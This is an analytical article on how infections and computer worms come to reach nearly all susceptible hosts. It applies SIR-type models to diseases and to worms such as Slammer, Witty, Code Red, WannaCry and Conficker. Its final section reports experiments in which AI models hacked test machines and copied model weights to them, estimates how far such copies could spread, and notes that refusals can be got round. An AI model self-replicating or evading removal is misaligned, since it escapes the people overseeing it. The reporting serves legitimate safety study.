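The remaining 5% need not have any special protection. New susceptible people are always being born, and each has had only a limited time to catch the virus. At a constant risk of 7.5% a year, 5% of people would still be uninfected at age 40. The real risk varies considerably with age and living conditions, so this is only a rough check, but it shows that a lifelong infection can reach nearly everyone without spreading fast.

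### Infected now and ever infected

The SIS model, in which recovery leaves no immunity, suits computers that someone cleans without fixing the flaw that let the infection in, as well as gonorrhoea. Researchers have also applied it to AI agents. Recovery returns hosts to the susceptible group, so

dI/dt = βI(1 − I) − γI

The infected fraction stops changing when the two terms on the right are equal. Dividing both by βI gives 1 − I = γ/β = 1/R0, so at equilibrium

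I = 1 − 1/R0

In the SIS model, the infected share of the population settles at the herd immunity threshold because recovered hosts become susceptible again. An SIR epidemic declines after passing that threshold.

With an R0 of 2, half of the hosts are infected at any time once the infection reaches equilibrium. Most of the others have recovered and will be infected again. If β is 0.4 per day and γ is 0.2, a susceptible host has an infection risk of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 per day. It stays susceptible for an average of five days and then infected for another five, so it catches the infection about 36 times a year.

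Hosts that have never had the infection face the same risk of 0.2 per day, so their number halves every three and a half days. After five weeks at equilibrium, only about one in a thousand of them is left. Even an R0 of 1.1 has this effect, but more slowly. Only 9% of hosts are infected at any time, but with the same γ, fewer than one in a thousand would remain uninfected for a year. In the SIR model, an infection with an R0 of 1.1 infects 18% of hosts and then dies out.

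Every host is infected sooner or later only if every host is exposed. People with no sexual partners, or with one faithful partner, will not catch gonorrhoea however long it circulates.

Schreiber, Huang and colleagues (2021) show in *Extinction and Quasi-Stationarity for Discrete-Time, Endemic SIS and SIR Models* that an infection in a finite population is certain to die out eventually, whatever its R0, because at some point all the infected hosts happen to recover before infecting anyone. But this can take a very long time. With an R0 of 2, an established infection lasts on average for roughly 50 infectious periods among 20 hosts and more than 100 million among 100 hosts.

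### How the susceptible pool refills

Most infections leave some immunity, and many of them still come back. In the SIRS model immunity lasts for a while and then disappears. The equilibrium follows from two facts. Each infected host must infect one other on average, so the susceptible fraction is again 1/R0. The remaining hosts are either infected or immune, in proportion to the time they spend in each state. If D is the mean infectious period and W is the mean duration of immunity,

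I = (1 − 1/R0) × D/(D + W)

For an R0 of 2, an infectious period of five days and a year of immunity, this gives 0.7% of hosts infected on any one day. Even so, a susceptible host waits only about a year for its next infection. Of the hosts that had never been infected at the start of a ten-year period at equilibrium, about one in 19,000 would still be uninfected at the end.

Real immunity tends to fade gradually. *Extending SIRS epidemics to allow for gradual waning of immunity* (2022) compares the SIRS model, in which immunity is complete and lasts a year on average, with a model in which immunity declines steadily to nothing over two years. Both give the same total protection, but more hosts are infected at equilibrium when immunity fades gradually. The difference is largest when immunity fades exponentially, which is the more realistic pattern.

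An infection can also persist if immunity never fades but is only partial. Suppose recovered hosts are 30% as easy to infect as hosts with no immunity. With an R0 of 5, an infected host would still infect 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 others in a population where everyone had already had the infection. *Final-Size Solutions for SIRI Models with Vaccination* calls the point where this number equals 1 the reinfection threshold. Above it, the infection becomes permanent and every host eventually catches it, whereas below it the epidemic ends with some hosts never infected.

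If recovery instead gives 70% of hosts complete immunity and the other 30% none, the epidemic always ends. Hosts without immunity can catch the infection again, but each recovery gives them another 70% chance of becoming permanently immune.

Births refill the susceptible pool more slowly, by adding hosts who have never had the infection. According to *Measles on the Edge*, measles uses up the susceptible children, almost disappears, and returns when enough new ones have been born. Before vaccination, children in developed countries caught measles at about the age of five on average. That corresponds to a risk of roughly 20% a year, and if the risk were the same at all ages, only about 2% of people would reach the age of 20 without catching it. People who escaped one epidemic usually caught measles in a later one.

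### SARS-CoV-2

COVID-19 shows how far the share of people ever infected can rise after a first wave. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported, based on blood donor tests, that about 70% of Americans aged 16 or over had caught the virus by the third quarter of 2022. The share must be higher now, because the virus has continued to circulate. If the other 30% have faced a 30% risk of infection each year since then, about 93% will have caught it by late 2026. That annual risk is an assumption, and old infections are increasingly hard to detect as antibodies decline.

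Researchers disagree about how much of the virus's return comes from fading immunity and how much from changes in the virus. Marenduzzo (2025), in *Oscillation in the SIRS model*, argues that loss of immunity, on a timescale of about ten weeks, is enough to explain the repeated waves of the Omicron variant. The SIRS model does produce waves without seasonal effects or new variants.

But if immunity lasts ten weeks, then with an R0 of 3 and an infectious period of five days, each person in the model catches the virus about three times a year at equilibrium, which is probably more often than most people do. The virus also evolved. Between December 2021 and December 2022, successive variants reduced the ability of existing antibodies to neutralise it about 35-fold. *Endemic means change as SARS-CoV-2 evolves* (2023) attributes the infection's persistence to waning immunity and re-exposure, with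 evolution and changes in behaviour affecting how much of it there is. Either waning immunity or viral evolution brings the virus back to people who escaped the first wave.

### Burnout after a first wave

An infection can return only if it survives the low point after its first wave. If it dies out then, which is called burnout, the hosts who escaped are safe until it is reintroduced. Burnout differs from chance extinction soon after an introduction. *The effect of seasonal birth pulses on pathogen persistence*, which models infections in wild mammals, also distinguishes burnout from extinction after the infection has become established.

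The depth of the low point can be estimated from the SIR model with births and deaths added. Let μ be the rate at which deaths remove hosts and births replace them. After the wave, few hosts are infected, so births raise the susceptible fraction at a rate of about μ(1 − S). Meanwhile the logarithm of the infected fraction changes at the rate γ(R0 × S − 1), which is negative until S recovers to 1/R0. Dividing the second rate by the first gives

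d(ln I)/dS = (γ/μ) × (R0 × S − 1)/(1 − S)

With an R0 of 2, the susceptible fraction S has to rise from 0.20 to 0.50, which would take births 33 years if people live for 70. Integrating over that range gives a fall in ln I of 0.128 × γ/μ. The ratio γ/μ is the length of a life measured in infectious periods, about 5,100 for a 70-year life and a five-day infection. The infected fraction would therefore fall by a factor of e^652, or about 10^283, and no population is large enough for even one infected host to remain after such a fall.

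Parsons, Bolker and colleagues (2024), in *The probability of epidemic burnout in the stochastic SIR model*, derived formulas for the probability of burnout and checked them against simulations of individual hosts. They conclude that burnout is almost certain when a typical short infection that leaves immunity spreads in a well-mixed human population of realistic size. Births alone therefore cannot explain why so many of these diseases persist.

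They also found that a longer infectious period always makes burnout less likely. Persistence is least likely at an intermediate R0, which is about 2.57 for the shortest infectious periods and falls to about 2 for longer ones.

In *The probability of epidemic fade-out is non-monotonic in transmission rate*, Ballard, Bean and Ross (2016) had found a similar peak in burnout near an R0 of 2 and explained it by comparing three epidemics. With an R0 of 1.3, the first wave is small and leaves the susceptible fraction only a little below the level at which infections can grow again, so the infection never becomes very rare. With an R0 of 5, the wave infects almost every susceptible host, but infections can grow again once the susceptible fraction has climbed back to 20%. With an R0 of 2, the wave is large and the wait is long, because the susceptible fraction must return to 50%.

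They also calculated how long hosts must stay infectious for an infection to have an even chance of surviving. The table converts their figures to years, assuming hosts live 70 years on average.

| Population | R0 about 1.5 | R0 about 2 | R0 about 4 | R0 about 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.9 years | 4.2 years | 2.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 10,000 | 2.1 years | 2.2 years | 1.7 years | 1.0 years |
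| 100,000 | 1.3 years | 1.4 years | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9 years | 1.1 years | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |

A few extra months of infectiousness can change the likely outcome from burnout to survival. In a population of a million with an R0 of about 2, the chance of burnout is 90% if hosts are infectious for 10 months and 10% if they are infectious for 15. Influenza and measles, which are infectious for days, are far below this range. Untreated HIV, which is infectious for around a decade, is well above it, as is Epstein-Barr virus.

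Ballard and colleagues suggest that letting a non-lethal infection spread may sometimes be better than reducing its R0, because the infection may die out after a larger first wave. This could help only within the fairly narrow range of infectious periods where the outcome is uncertain, and it would mean accepting more infections in exchange for a chance that the infection dies out.

Population size strongly affects the probability of burnout within that range. *WKB theory of epidemic fade-out in stochastic populations* (Meerson and Sasorov, 2009) found that this probability falls exponentially as the population grows, if other conditions stay the same. A 50% chance of burnout in one population would fall to about 25% in a population twice as large and about 6% in one four times as large.

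Waning immunity helps an infection persist far more than a larger population does. If immunity to the five-day infection above lasted a year instead of a lifetime, the susceptible pool would refill within months, and the infected fraction would reach a low of about six hosts per million half a year after the peak. At that point the infection could easily die out in an isolated city of a million, but in a population of 8 billion, about 50,000 people would still have it.

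In *The probability that an Emerging Infectious Disease will Burn Out*, Bolker and Dushoff report the same contrast from a fuller analysis of the SIRS model, done with colleagues. They conclude that SARS-CoV-2 was almost certain to persist once it had taken off.

### The size of community an infection needs

Measles leaves lifelong immunity and is infectious for only days, so by this reasoning it should burn out. It did so in isolated places such as the Faroe Islands but persisted for generations in large cities. According to the review *Urban Scaling of Health Outcomes*, the statistician Maurice Bartlett put the dividing line, now called the critical community size, at 300,000 to 400,000 people. Below that size, measles repeatedly died out between epidemics.

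The model in *WKB calculation of an epidemic outbreak distribution* (2011) behaves in much the same way. With a population of 2 million, the number infected rises and falls without reaching zero. With 300,000, the infection occasionally dies out, and with 100,000, most outbreaks start with a case from outside and soon end.

These figures do not contradict Parsons and colleagues, because they describe an established infection. Most adults in a pre-vaccination city were immune, and each epidemic among the children was small compared with a first wave in a population with no immunity, so infections did not fall as low between epidemics. These figures do not explain how measles survived its first wave.

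Part of the answer is probably that human populations are not well mixed. Towns have their epidemics at different times, so a town that has lost the infection can catch it again from another. *Infection Spreading and Stochastic Extinction in Finite Spatially Inhomogeneous Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible and Susceptible-Infected-Recovered* (2026) simulates two kinds of neighbouring region. A region where hosts can be reinfected keeps exporting cases to its neighbour for as long as the two remain connected. A region where hosts become immune exports only a single pulse of cases, but that pulse can start a lasting infection next door if hosts there can be reinfected. A pulse that reaches the border starts a lasting infection more often when the regions are larger.

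The critical size also depends on how fast the susceptible pool refills. For whooping cough in England and Wales, *Estimating the Duration of Pertussis Immunity Using Epidemiological Signatures* puts the critical size at between 150,000 and 250,000 people before vaccination and between 800,000 and a million afterwards. In the paper's model, longer immunity also raises it.

An infection that lasts for life can persist in a very small population. Researchers who tested blood from isolated Amazonian communities in the 1960s and 1970s found Epstein-Barr virus and its relatives well established in groups of a few hundred people, far too few to sustain measles. A single person can carry such a virus for decades, until there are enough new children for it to infect.

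## Computer worms that reached nearly every vulnerable machine

Epstein-Barr virus takes decades to reach about 95% of people, but in January 2003 a computer worm called Slammer infected more than 90% of the machines vulnerable to it in about 10 minutes. Some worms have infected nearly every vulnerable machine, while others stopped much earlier. The reasons are often clearer than for diseases, because researchers can read a worm's code and measure its traffic.

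### Random scanning

An infected machine picks an internet address at random, sends an attack to it, and picks another. Most of these attacks go to unused addresses or to machines without the flaw the worm exploits. A vulnerable machine that receives one becomes infected and starts doing the same.

The standard internet address has 32 bits, so there are 2^32 addresses, or about 4.3 billion. If V of them belong to vulnerable machines, a random scan finds one with probability V/2^32. A machine that sends c scans per second therefore has a transmission rate of

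β = c × V/2^32

Multiplying β by the average time an infected machine keeps scanning gives R0. In *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005) calculate R0 as the total number of scans per machine times V/2^32, and prove that a worm is certain to die out if R0 is 1 or less. For the Code Red worm of 2001, which had about 360,000 vulnerable machines, the limit is 11,930 scans per machine. For Slammer, they assume 120,000 vulnerable machines and get a limit of 35,791 scans.

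Only the number of scans matters here, not their speed, just as R0 alone determines the final size in the SIR model. Sellke and colleagues therefore propose limiting how many different addresses a machine can contact over several weeks. Limiting scans per second would only slow a worm. They calculate that with a cap of 10,000 addresses per machine, there is a 99% chance that Code Red would have infected fewer than 360 machines.

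Random scanning closely matches the mixing that the SIR equations assume, because an infected machine is as likely to reach one vulnerable machine as any other. This is rarely true of people, or of email viruses that spread through address books. Chance also matters little once a worm has taken off in a large population. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, simulated a worm 100 times among a million machines, starting with 10 infected. At any moment, the number infected differed between runs by at most 0.23% of the population.

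### Slammer's growth

Slammer exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software and its desktop version. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. The whole worm fitted into one 404-byte packet, and an infected machine could send copies without waiting for replies, so it sent them as fast as its connection allowed. Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimate in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that each infected machine sent an average of about 4,000 scans per second early in the outbreak. The fastest machine they observed sent 26,000 per second.

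They recorded about 75,000 infected addresses. Using that as the number of vulnerable machines gives

β = 4,000 × 75,000/4.3 billion = 0.07 per second

At first, each infected machine therefore infected another about every 14 seconds. At that rate, the number of infected machines would double every ln(2)/0.07 seconds, or about 10 seconds. This is close to the doubling time that Moore and colleagues report, which is 8.5 seconds, give or take one second.

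The true doubling time may have been even shorter. Moore and colleagues treat 8.5 seconds as equivalent to about 7 new infections per infected machine per minute. At that rate, each machine infects another every 8.5 seconds on average, but under exponential growth the number of infected machines doubles about every 6 seconds. Their doubling time of 37 minutes for Code Red seems to have the same problem, since at the fitted rate of 1.6 infections per hour, each machine infects another every 37 minutes but the total doubles every 26 minutes.

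*Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a later article by the same team, fits an early rate of 6.7 infections per minute. The formula gives this rate if 120,000 machines were vulnerable, as Sellke and colleagues assume. The count of 75,000 is a lower bound, so a larger vulnerable population is plausible.

The SI model, which is SIR with no removal, predicts that at an infection rate of 0.07 per second, Slammer would spread from one machine to 90% of vulnerable machines in a little over three minutes. In reality, growth slowed because Slammer's scans began to overload the networks that carried them, and infected machines competed for the same bandwidth. If 75,000 machines had each sent 4,000 scans per second, the total would have been 300 million per second, but the measured total peaked at about 55 million within three minutes.

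### Why filtering came too late

Within an hour, many network operators were blocking Slammer's packets. They were unusually easy to block because they were easy to recognise and their port had few other important uses. The filters reduced congestion, but Moore and colleagues conclude that they did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every susceptible machine already had the worm.

The final-size relation shows how far too late an hour was. If infected machines had kept scanning for an average of one hour, R0 would have been

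R0 = 0.07 × 3,600 = about 250

An R0 of just over 11 is enough to leave only one of 75,000 machines uninfected on average. With an R0 of 250, the expected number is effectively zero. The figure of 250 ignores congestion, which limited each machine to an average of about 730 scans per second at the peak. But even at that rate, an hour of scanning would give an R0 of about 46.

Infected machines would have had to stop scanning after less than three minutes on average for any machines to have a good chance of escaping. Preventing the epidemic altogether would have required an average of 14 seconds or less, and no human response could have been that fast.

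### Where the 90% comes from

Nobody had a list of vulnerable machines to check after the outbreak, so Moore and colleagues inferred the 90% from the total scanning rate, which they estimated by monitoring networks of known size. For example, a network with one in every 65,536 internet addresses should receive about one in 65,536 random scans, so multiplying its count by 65,536 gives an estimate for the whole internet.

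At 55 million scans per second, each address is scanned about every 78 seconds on average. The chance that an address receives no scan in t seconds is exp(−t/78), which falls to 10% after three minutes and to 0.05% after ten. Moore and colleagues estimate, more cautiously, that scanning 90% of the internet at this rate would take a little over ten minutes. Since a scan infects any vulnerable machine it reaches, the proportion of addresses scanned is also an estimate of the proportion of vulnerable machines infected.

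The estimate depends on the scans being spread evenly. Slammer's random number generator was faulty, so each copy cycled through only part of the address space. But the copies started at different points, so Moore and colleagues argue that together they covered every address about equally. The fault also hid some infected machines from the monitors, so 75,000 is a minimum. Congestion is a larger source of uncertainty, because some networks failed under the load and machines behind them may have received fewer scans.

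This method is more convincing than assuming that a worm has run out of hosts when the number of infected machines levels off, because patching or network congestion can also make it level off. Sellke and colleagues, for example, use the number of machines that Code Red infected as an estimate of the number that were vulnerable, which they acknowledge is a lower bound. Under that estimate, the worm reached 100% of vulnerable machines by assumption.

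### Witty, which destroyed its hosts

Unlike Slammer, the Witty worm of March 2004 gradually destroyed its hosts' files, so it tests whether a worm that kills its hosts leaves more of them uninfected. It attacked firewall products from the company Internet Security Systems one day after the flaw became public. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, estimate that it infected at most 12,000 machines. The number of active infected machines peaked after about 45 minutes, by which time most vulnerable machines had been infected.

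An infected machine sent an average of 357 packets per second. The formula gives

β = 357 × 12,000/4.3 billion = 0.001 per second

which is about 3.6 infections per hour. Half of the infected machines were inactive after 12 hours. If machines dropped out at a constant rate, the average one stayed active for 12/ln(2) hours, or about 17 hours. R0 was therefore about 3.6 × 17, or roughly 60. (Shannon and Moore's article gives the size of the address pool as 4.3 million, a misprint for 4.3 billion. The smaller number would make R0 about 60,000.)

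An R0 of 60 is probably too low. In the SI model, a worm sending 357 packets per second from each infected machine would take almost two hours to reach 90% of the vulnerable machines. During the peak, infected machines sent an average of 970 packets per second. At that rate, the worm would take about 40 minutes, which is much closer to what happened, and R0 would be about 170. The packet rates are also underestimates. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, found that the monitoring network's connection was full for most of the outbreak and lost nearly 30% of the packets.

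Witty could destroy its hosts and still have a large R0 because the destruction was slow. After every 20,000 packets, or about once a minute, the worm picked one of eight disk numbers at random. If the machine had a disk with that number, Witty overwrote a small block at a random position on it. Kumar and colleagues could count the disks in 100 infected machines, and 52 had only one, so seven out of eight attempts on those machines did no damage. An average machine with one disk would have made about 1,100 attempts in 17 hours, and about 140 would have overwritten data. By then it would have infected dozens of other machines if all the vulnerable ones had still been susceptible.

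Fewer machines would have been infected if infected ones had become inactive sooner. The table shows how long, on average, an infected machine would have had to stay active to produce each outcome. It uses the early rates of 4,000 scans per second for Slammer and 357 for Witty, and ignores congestion.

| Outcome | Slammer | Witty |
|---|---|---|
| No epidemic (R0 of 1) | 14 seconds | 17 minutes |
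| 20% of vulnerable machines escape (R0 of 2) | 29 seconds | 33 minutes |
| 0.7% escape (R0 of 5) | 72 seconds | 84 minutes |
| About one machine escapes | 2.7 minutes | 2.6 hours |

These figures come from the ordinary final-size relation, which still applies to Witty because random scanning is density-dependent.

Witty also infected 110 machines in its first 10 seconds, far too many for random scanning to explain. Kumar and colleagues traced most of them to a single US military installation and concluded that the attacker had a list of vulnerable addresses. The worm had infected 160 machines after 30 seconds, which let it skip more than seven doublings. That saved about half an hour at the higher scanning rate but made almost no difference to how many machines Witty could eventually reach.

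#### The machines Witty missed

Witty missed some vulnerable machines because of how it generated addresses, not because infected machines stopped working. It built each address by joining parts of two consecutive random numbers, a method that could never produce 431,554,560 of the possible addresses, or 10.05% of the total. Kumar and colleagues conclude that about 10% of vulnerable machines were never infected.

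Their other figures suggest that a slightly smaller share escaped infection. Witty scanned some addresses twice as often as normal and never scanned exactly the same number of others. Since 1,409 infected machines had addresses in the first group, about 1,400 vulnerable machines should have had addresses in the second. Researchers nevertheless saw 404 infected machines in the second group. Some were on the attacker's list, some caught the worm while monitoring traffic meant for other machines, and others had probably changed address. That leaves about 1,000 uninfected machines out of some 13,500, or between 7% and 8%.

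These machines had a susceptibility of zero, so a larger R0 would not have infected them. Almost none of the machines that Witty could scan can have escaped by luck. At the peak, infected machines sent 11 million packets per second, enough for each reachable address to receive about one every six or seven minutes. At that rate, the chance of an address receiving none for an hour is about one in 10,000.

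### Code Red and the people who patched

Code Red spread slowly enough for people to interfere. It attacked Microsoft's IIS web server software. An infected machine scanned only about 11 addresses per second because it waited for replies. The first version, released in July 2001, spread poorly because every copy scanned the same list of addresses. A corrected version began to spread on 19 July. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown counted more than 359,000 infected addresses in less than 14 hours, with a peak of more than 2,000 new infections per minute.

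Zou and colleagues argue that this was well short of saturation. An earlier analysis had used the SI model and concluded that almost every vulnerable server online had caught the worm by 19:00 UTC. Zou and colleagues put the share at about 60%. Their model starts from SIR and adds two effects. As the worm becomes known, people patch machines that have not yet caught it, and as more machines scan, congestion slows each of them down. Writing J for the fraction of machines that have ever been infected, the equations are

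dS/dt = −βSI − μSJ

dI/dt = βSI − γI

β = β0 × (1 − I)^3

The term μSJ represents patching, which speeds up as J grows because more people have heard about the worm. Zou and colleagues set β0 to 0.8, γ to 0.05 and μ to 0.06, so R0 is 0.8/0.05, or 16. In the ordinary SIR model, an R0 of 16 would leave an average of 0.1 machines in a million uninfected. In the model with patching and congestion, about a quarter of the machines are still uninfected when the worm disappears, because somebody patched them first.

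In the SIR model behind the final-size relation, a susceptible host escapes infection only by avoiding every transmission until the epidemic ends. Here, people protect susceptible machines while the worm's epidemic is still growing, and congestion gives them more time to do it.

The 60% figure is uncertain. Zou and colleagues chose their parameters to match the data, and nobody knows how many servers were vulnerable. Their best evidence is that scanning declined over the last few hours of 19 July, which the SI model cannot explain. They count more than 150,000 machines that stopped scanning before midnight. However, the worm was programmed to stop spreading at midnight UTC, and Moore, Shannon and Brown found that most of the machines stopped scanning in the last hour. Some of them may have stopped early because their clocks were fast.

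The worm restarted on 1 August, as programmed, and infected about 275,000 addresses that day. Moore, Shannon and Brown surveyed the machines infected in July and found that about 32% had the patch by 1 August, which would leave about 244,000 still vulnerable. At least 31,000 of the August infections were therefore at addresses that had not been infected in July. Some of those machines may have escaped infection in July, but others had probably come online since then or changed address.

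Counts of infected addresses over longer periods are very unreliable because many internet providers gave a machine a new address each time it connected, so one infected machine could be counted many times. Between 2 and 16 August, Moore, Shannon and Brown saw about two million infected addresses, but never more than 143,000 active in the same ten minutes.

Code Red also resembled an SIS infection in that machines could be reinfected. Restarting a machine removed the worm from its memory but left the flaw in place, and many machines caught the worm again while their owners were installing the patch. Zou and colleagues still prefer a model with permanent removal, because people who clean a machine are likely to patch it too.

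The table compares estimates of R0 for the three worms with the R0 at which only one vulnerable machine, on average, would escape infection in the SIR model.

| Worm | Vulnerable machines | Estimated R0 | R0 at which about one escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | At least 75,000 | 250, if active for an hour | 11 |
| Witty | About 12,000 | 60 or more | 9 |
| Code Red | At least 360,000 | 16, from the fitted model | 13 |

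All three estimates are above the value in the last column, but Code Red's only slightly. If Code Red had scanned somewhat less, or machines had stayed infected for a somewhat shorter time, some susceptible machines could have escaped infection even without being patched.

### WannaCry and the kill switch

The WannaCry worm appeared on 12 May 2017 and encrypted the files on infected Windows machines, demanding a ransom to unlock them. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), a review of the attack's effects on England's health service, WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

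Each new copy first tried to contact a particular web domain and shut down if it got an answer. Nobody had registered the domain when the outbreak began, so the copies continued. That evening a security researcher registered it while studying the worm. From then on, a newly infected machine that could reach the domain neither encrypted files nor scanned for other machines. In the SIR model, this means its infectious period fell to almost zero, which reduced R0 to almost zero as well.

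The machines were still as susceptible as before. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), a report from the company that employed the researcher, estimates that the worm damaged a few hundred thousand machines before the domain became active, then broke into another two to three million without damaging them. The company thinks the total could have reached tens of millions or more without the kill switch. By those figures, the worm had damaged only a few percent of vulnerable machines when the kill switch took effect.

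These estimates are rough because they come from counts of contacts with the domain, and one address can represent a single machine or a whole office. Kryptos Logic identified about 727,000 addresses that probably belonged to infected machines over two weeks, and inferred the larger totals from repeated contacts. It also had a commercial interest in showing that its work had prevented much damage. The evidence that most vulnerable machines were still open to attack is stronger, because new break-ins continued for at least two weeks.

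The protection lasted only as long as the domain stayed reachable. Attackers repeatedly flooded it with traffic, at first using Mirai, a network of hijacked devices. If they had knocked it offline in the first two days, WannaCry could have started spreading again, as an epidemic can after an early lockdown is lifted. Some internet providers may have put their customers at risk by blocking the domain, since a copy that could not reach it would continue its attack. Altered versions of the worm appeared within about a day, but they contained their own kill switches, and researchers quickly registered those domains too.

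### Conficker's slow decline

Conficker began spreading in November 2008, and almost nothing removed it from the machines it infected. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. A group of companies and researchers soon cut off its operators' control by blocking or registering the domains that infected machines contacted for instructions. Unlike WannaCry's kill switch, this did not shut the worm down, and the machines stayed infected.

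More than five million computers still had Conficker in early 2011. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million still infected six years after the worm's release. Across the 62 countries it tracked, the median decline in infected machines was 37% per year, so an average infection lasted a little over two years, compared with about 17 hours for Witty. At that rate, five million infected machines at the start of 2011 would fall to about 900,000 by autumn 2014, close to the number the paper reports.

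Conficker lasted partly because it blocked Windows updates, antivirus programs and security websites, the usual ways of removing a worm. Many owners had little reason to notice it, since its operators had abandoned it and it did little visible harm. Several countries set up national centres to help people clean infected machines, but Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect on how fast infections declined. Owners seem to have cleaned infected machines even more slowly than they replaced old computers running Windows XP, so many infections may have ended only when someone threw the machine away.

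With a two-year infectious period, even a slow worm could have a very large R0. There is no reliable count of vulnerable machines, so we can't tell whether Conficker reached nearly all of them. But it does show that a worm can persist for years without its creators' control if removal is slow enough.

### Vulnerable machines and all machines

Slammer infected 90% of vulnerable machines, but these were a very small part of the internet. A machine was vulnerable only if it ran the affected Microsoft database software, lacked a six-month-old patch and was open to packets from outside. There was about one such machine for every 57,000 internet addresses. Well over 100 million machines were online, and Slammer infected less than 0.1% of them.

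The same distinction applies to the other worms. A survey that Zou and colleagues cite counted about 6 million IIS web servers in June 2001. Code Red's 359,000 infections would be about 6% of that total, but the comparison is imperfect because many of the infected machines were home or office computers whose owners probably did not know they were running a web server. About a third of all machines still lacked the Conficker patch in January 2009, but the original version could infect only those that were also online, with certain ports open and no firewall in the way. Conficker infected millions of machines, but hundreds of millions must have lacked the patch, so firewalls and closed ports probably protected most unpatched machines.

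The 90% is still a final size in the usual sense, because patched and shielded machines are like people who are immune before an epidemic begins. But how much of the internet a worm can reach depends far more on how many machines are vulnerable than on the few vulnerable machines that escape by chance.

Patching a machine protects it but does little to protect the others. At Slammer's R0 of 250, the herd immunity threshold is 1 − 1/250, or 99.6%. If people had patched half of the 75,000 vulnerable machines before Slammer appeared, R0 would have fallen to 125, and the worm would still have reached nearly all of the rest. Preventing an epidemic would have required patching all but about 300 machines. For Witty, with an R0 of 60, the number is about 200.

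The number of machines susceptible to a worm also depends on how many ways it can infect a machine. A version of Conficker released in December 2008 could also spread through USB drives and shared folders with weak passwords, which let it reach machines that had the patch or were behind a firewall. An AI-driven worm that could find a different weakness in each machine might have many more susceptible hosts than any worm limited to a few fixed methods.

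## What experiments show about copying and spread in AI systems

Each of the worms above was a fixed program that attacked every machine in much the same way. Three things can spread among AI systems, and each needs a different kind of host.

A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds. They can fill more than 100 gigabytes, and running a large model requires a machine with powerful graphics processors. An agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it use tools and work through many steps on its own. An agent's files and instructions can spread without the weights, because a new copy can use a model that is already running somewhere. A behavior can spread without the weights, files or instructions being copied, if one agent sees what another has done and does the same.

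| What spreads | Host | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A machine that can run the model | Deleting the files or disconnecting the machine |
| Files or instructions | A machine, or an agent that somebody already runs | Cleaning the machine, or the agent's settings and memory |
| Behaviour | An agent's current working session | Correcting the agent or ending the session |

### Copying a model's weights

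Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether a model could break into another machine and set up a working model there (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). Each target had no defences and one flaw that was deliberately easy to exploit. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The table leaves out attempts in which the model refused the task.

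| Model making the copy | Weights it copied | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |

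Anyone can download the weights of the Qwen models, but the Claude and GPT models have no access to their own, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B. A machine that Opus 4.6 breaks into therefore ends up running Qwen. Qwen would have to make the next copy, and its own success rate is 19% or less, so the 81% for Opus is not a rate at which Opus could spread.

The first copy of Qwen3.5-122B made a second copy in 9% of attempts, and the second made a third in 6%. Each generation faced a different target, so the decline may come from harder targets rather than worse copies.

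In another test, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, one after another. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention. The researchers then stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working. Each copy had only one machine to attack next, so this chain could not have grown exponentially however capable the model was.

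R0 is the success rate multiplied by the average number of attempts a copy makes before it is removed. At a success rate of p, a copy must therefore average 1/p attempts to replace itself, which is about three attempts at 33% and 17 at 6%. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder. One attempt per hour for 10 days would be 240 attempts, which at a 33% success rate would give an R0 of about 80.

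But that calculation assumes every copy can find 240 machines that are as easy to break into as the test targets and have suitable processors. Air and colleagues gave the models the address of each target, and they think finding such machines is probably the main obstacle to spread outside the laboratory. Only a small fraction of internet servers have the necessary processors, though that fraction is growing and capable models are getting smaller. Palisade also published a simulator, which The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes as extrapolating from the test results to the real world. The simulator assumes that real machines are as vulnerable as the test targets, which nobody has measured.

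Refusals also reduced the number of copies. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time in the first generation, never in the second and 78% of the time in the third. With refusals counted as failures, it made a third-generation copy in 6 of 421 attempts. A refusal lowers the transmission rate but doesn't make the target immune, because another copy may attack the same machine. Rewording the request could get around refusals, and anyone who has a model's weights can train it not to refuse.

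A review from October 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, calls the evidence on autonomous replication conflicting. It covers only two studies, both from 2025. One showed that a model could copy itself if it already had access to the target machine. The other, RepliBench, tested the necessary skills separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but the review concludes that the models fell short of full replication. The Palisade tests go further than either study, because the models broke into a machine, copied the weights to it and started again from there. They do not resolve the review's other objection, that no model has yet had to acquire resources and evade detection over a long period.

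### Whether agents make copies without being told to

The Palisade models had instructions to copy themselves. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined what agents do when copying is only one way to finish a job. They put 21 models in charge of an online service that could become overloaded. An agent could relieve the load by starting more copies of itself on machines it had permission to use.

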